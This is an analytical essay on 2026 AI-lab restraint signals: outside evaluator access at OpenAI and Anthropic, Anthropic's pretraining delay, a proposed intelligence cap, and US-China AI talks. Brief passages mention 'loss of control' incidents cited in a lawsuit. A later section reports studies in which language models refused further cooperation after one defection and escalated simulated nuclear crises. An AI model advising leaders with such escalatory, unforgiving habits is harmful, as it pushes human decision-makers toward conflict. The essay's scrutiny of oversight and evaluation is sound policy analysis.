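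OpenAI gave the outside assessors less access than Altman had promised. Apollo has four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such access, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, carrying the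 NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which makes the refusal itself evidence.

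It is unclear whether OpenAI's programme was a reply to Anthropic. Its announcement did not mention Altman's promise, but cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September agreement in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI was also under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, and California sued it at about the same time, citing 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". As with the Soviet vote on Yemen in 1963, the order of events suggests reciprocation more strongly than the reasons for the programme do. Altman's pledge, made within hours, is better evidence that Anthropic's example had some influence.

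Laboratory subjects had only one move to check at a time, but evaluators of AI developers may miss a good deal even with wide access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgment than human researchers.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside scrutiny can produce a finding that is awkward for the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This contradicted the impression that Anthropic had itself slowed while calling for a slower pace, though investors may have welcomed it. METR used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data.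 Redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates, and its own team disagreed on some points. The review began before the September pledge and was separate from the embedded team.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay, which makes the delay the clearest restraint signal of the year.

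UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's pause, dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were following. It also reports that the company moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make theft harder. These measures resemble the behavior of the accomplice in Deutsch's experiment who protected himself without hitting back. A company that holds back has more to fear from a rival that steals its work, and better security reduces that risk without threatening anyone.

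It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Smaller experiments continued, so it lost less than six weeks of progress. Even with all six weeks lost, a company improving at twice the previous year's rate would still have improved at about 1.8 times that rate. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously think the delay would do much harm. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news also moves share prices.

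Amodei announced the delay only after it had begun, whereas Osgood wanted the announcement first. Google had not heard of the delay when it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so those releases were not a rejection of it. They are evidence only that Amodei's general appeal in September had not slowed Google.

Anthropic also made a second, much smaller commitment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei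 himself recommends as law would total 12 to 18 months.

A company determined to win could probably accept a 14-day wait, especially if it needed much of that time to test the model anyway, so in Kydd's terms the wait reveals little about the company's intentions. It could still be useful as practice for a longer wait, and Amodei describes it as an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

OpenAI's statement appeared a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI committed to publishing its own figures, although they are commercially sensitive, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step toward a common yardstick.

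OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already presented the perplexity idea on 22 November, so the two statements may not be the exchange they appear to be. He also admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach.

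### Washington and Beijing

Governments can also undo a company's signal of restraint. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination among companies are legally challenging and need government support. A unilateral step avoids that obstacle because it needs no agreement, so Osgood's method is more practical for companies than a negotiated slowdown. But Trump showed no interest in supporting the second step, and the third depends on him and Xi Jinping.

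Chinese commentary was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which described Amodei's essay as an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and to preserve an American monopoly. This looks like the devaluation that Ross and Stillinger found when people were told a proposal came from a rival, but the essay also gave the newspaper grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

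Osgood's fifth rule was to keep threats out of a conciliatory policy. Amodei's essay is conciliatory toward other American companies but firm toward China, and both audiences read the same text. He argues that restraint would be dangerous if an authoritarian state used it to catch up. He may be right, but this firmness means the essay could not also reassure Beijing.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which also announce a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI.

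The two sides agreed to the channel jointly, so neither took a first step that the other could reciprocate. Each gave up almost nothing, because neither accepted a limit on its work. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but it came without the kind of concessions made around the time of the hotline. Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

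A channel could still make later restraint easier, because a government that quickly learns of an accident has less reason to suspect an attack. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, each side will find it easier to judge the other's later claims of caution.

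### Language models as players

Officials and executives may come to ask AI systems how to answer a rival's concession, so it matters how these systems behave in games that involve similar choices. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had language models play each other, simple programmed strategies and people. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, though it behaved differently when given more information about that player. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three more recent models in charge of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. An adviser with these habits would discourage both the first concession and the patience that GRIT requires. However,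 the instructions and the game may have shaped the behaviour, and a model that plays a leader in a fictional crisis may advise a real leader differently.

### Is a small step better than none?

Optimists can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily. Amodei's pledge drew a matching pledge within hours, and METR was working inside Anthropic a month later. On this view, the narrow access at OpenAI and the 14-day wait are the small first steps that Osgood recommended, and the companies can go further as trust grows.

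A sceptic would say that companies reciprocated less when it required action. They readily matched a promise of openness, but by early December no rival had announced a delay in response to Anthropic's. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. If he is right, a small step could do harm by persuading the public that the companies have the danger under control. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first and because he believes that careful companies can build it safely.

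The commentator thezvi takes a position between them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he calls the evaluator commitments excellent but argues that they have not fully held up in practice, since the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy requires it to race for the lead to influence others, which makes its rivals race too.

The theory of costly signals suggests how to tell these readings apart. If the companies are building trust, the steps should grow and become easier to check, and rivals should begin to make sacrifices of their own. If they are protecting their reputations, the steps should stay small enough that a company determined to compete could still take them. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay past January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. That condition depends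 only on Anthropic's own work, so OpenAI or Google would have to match the delay without any promise of a larger step in return.
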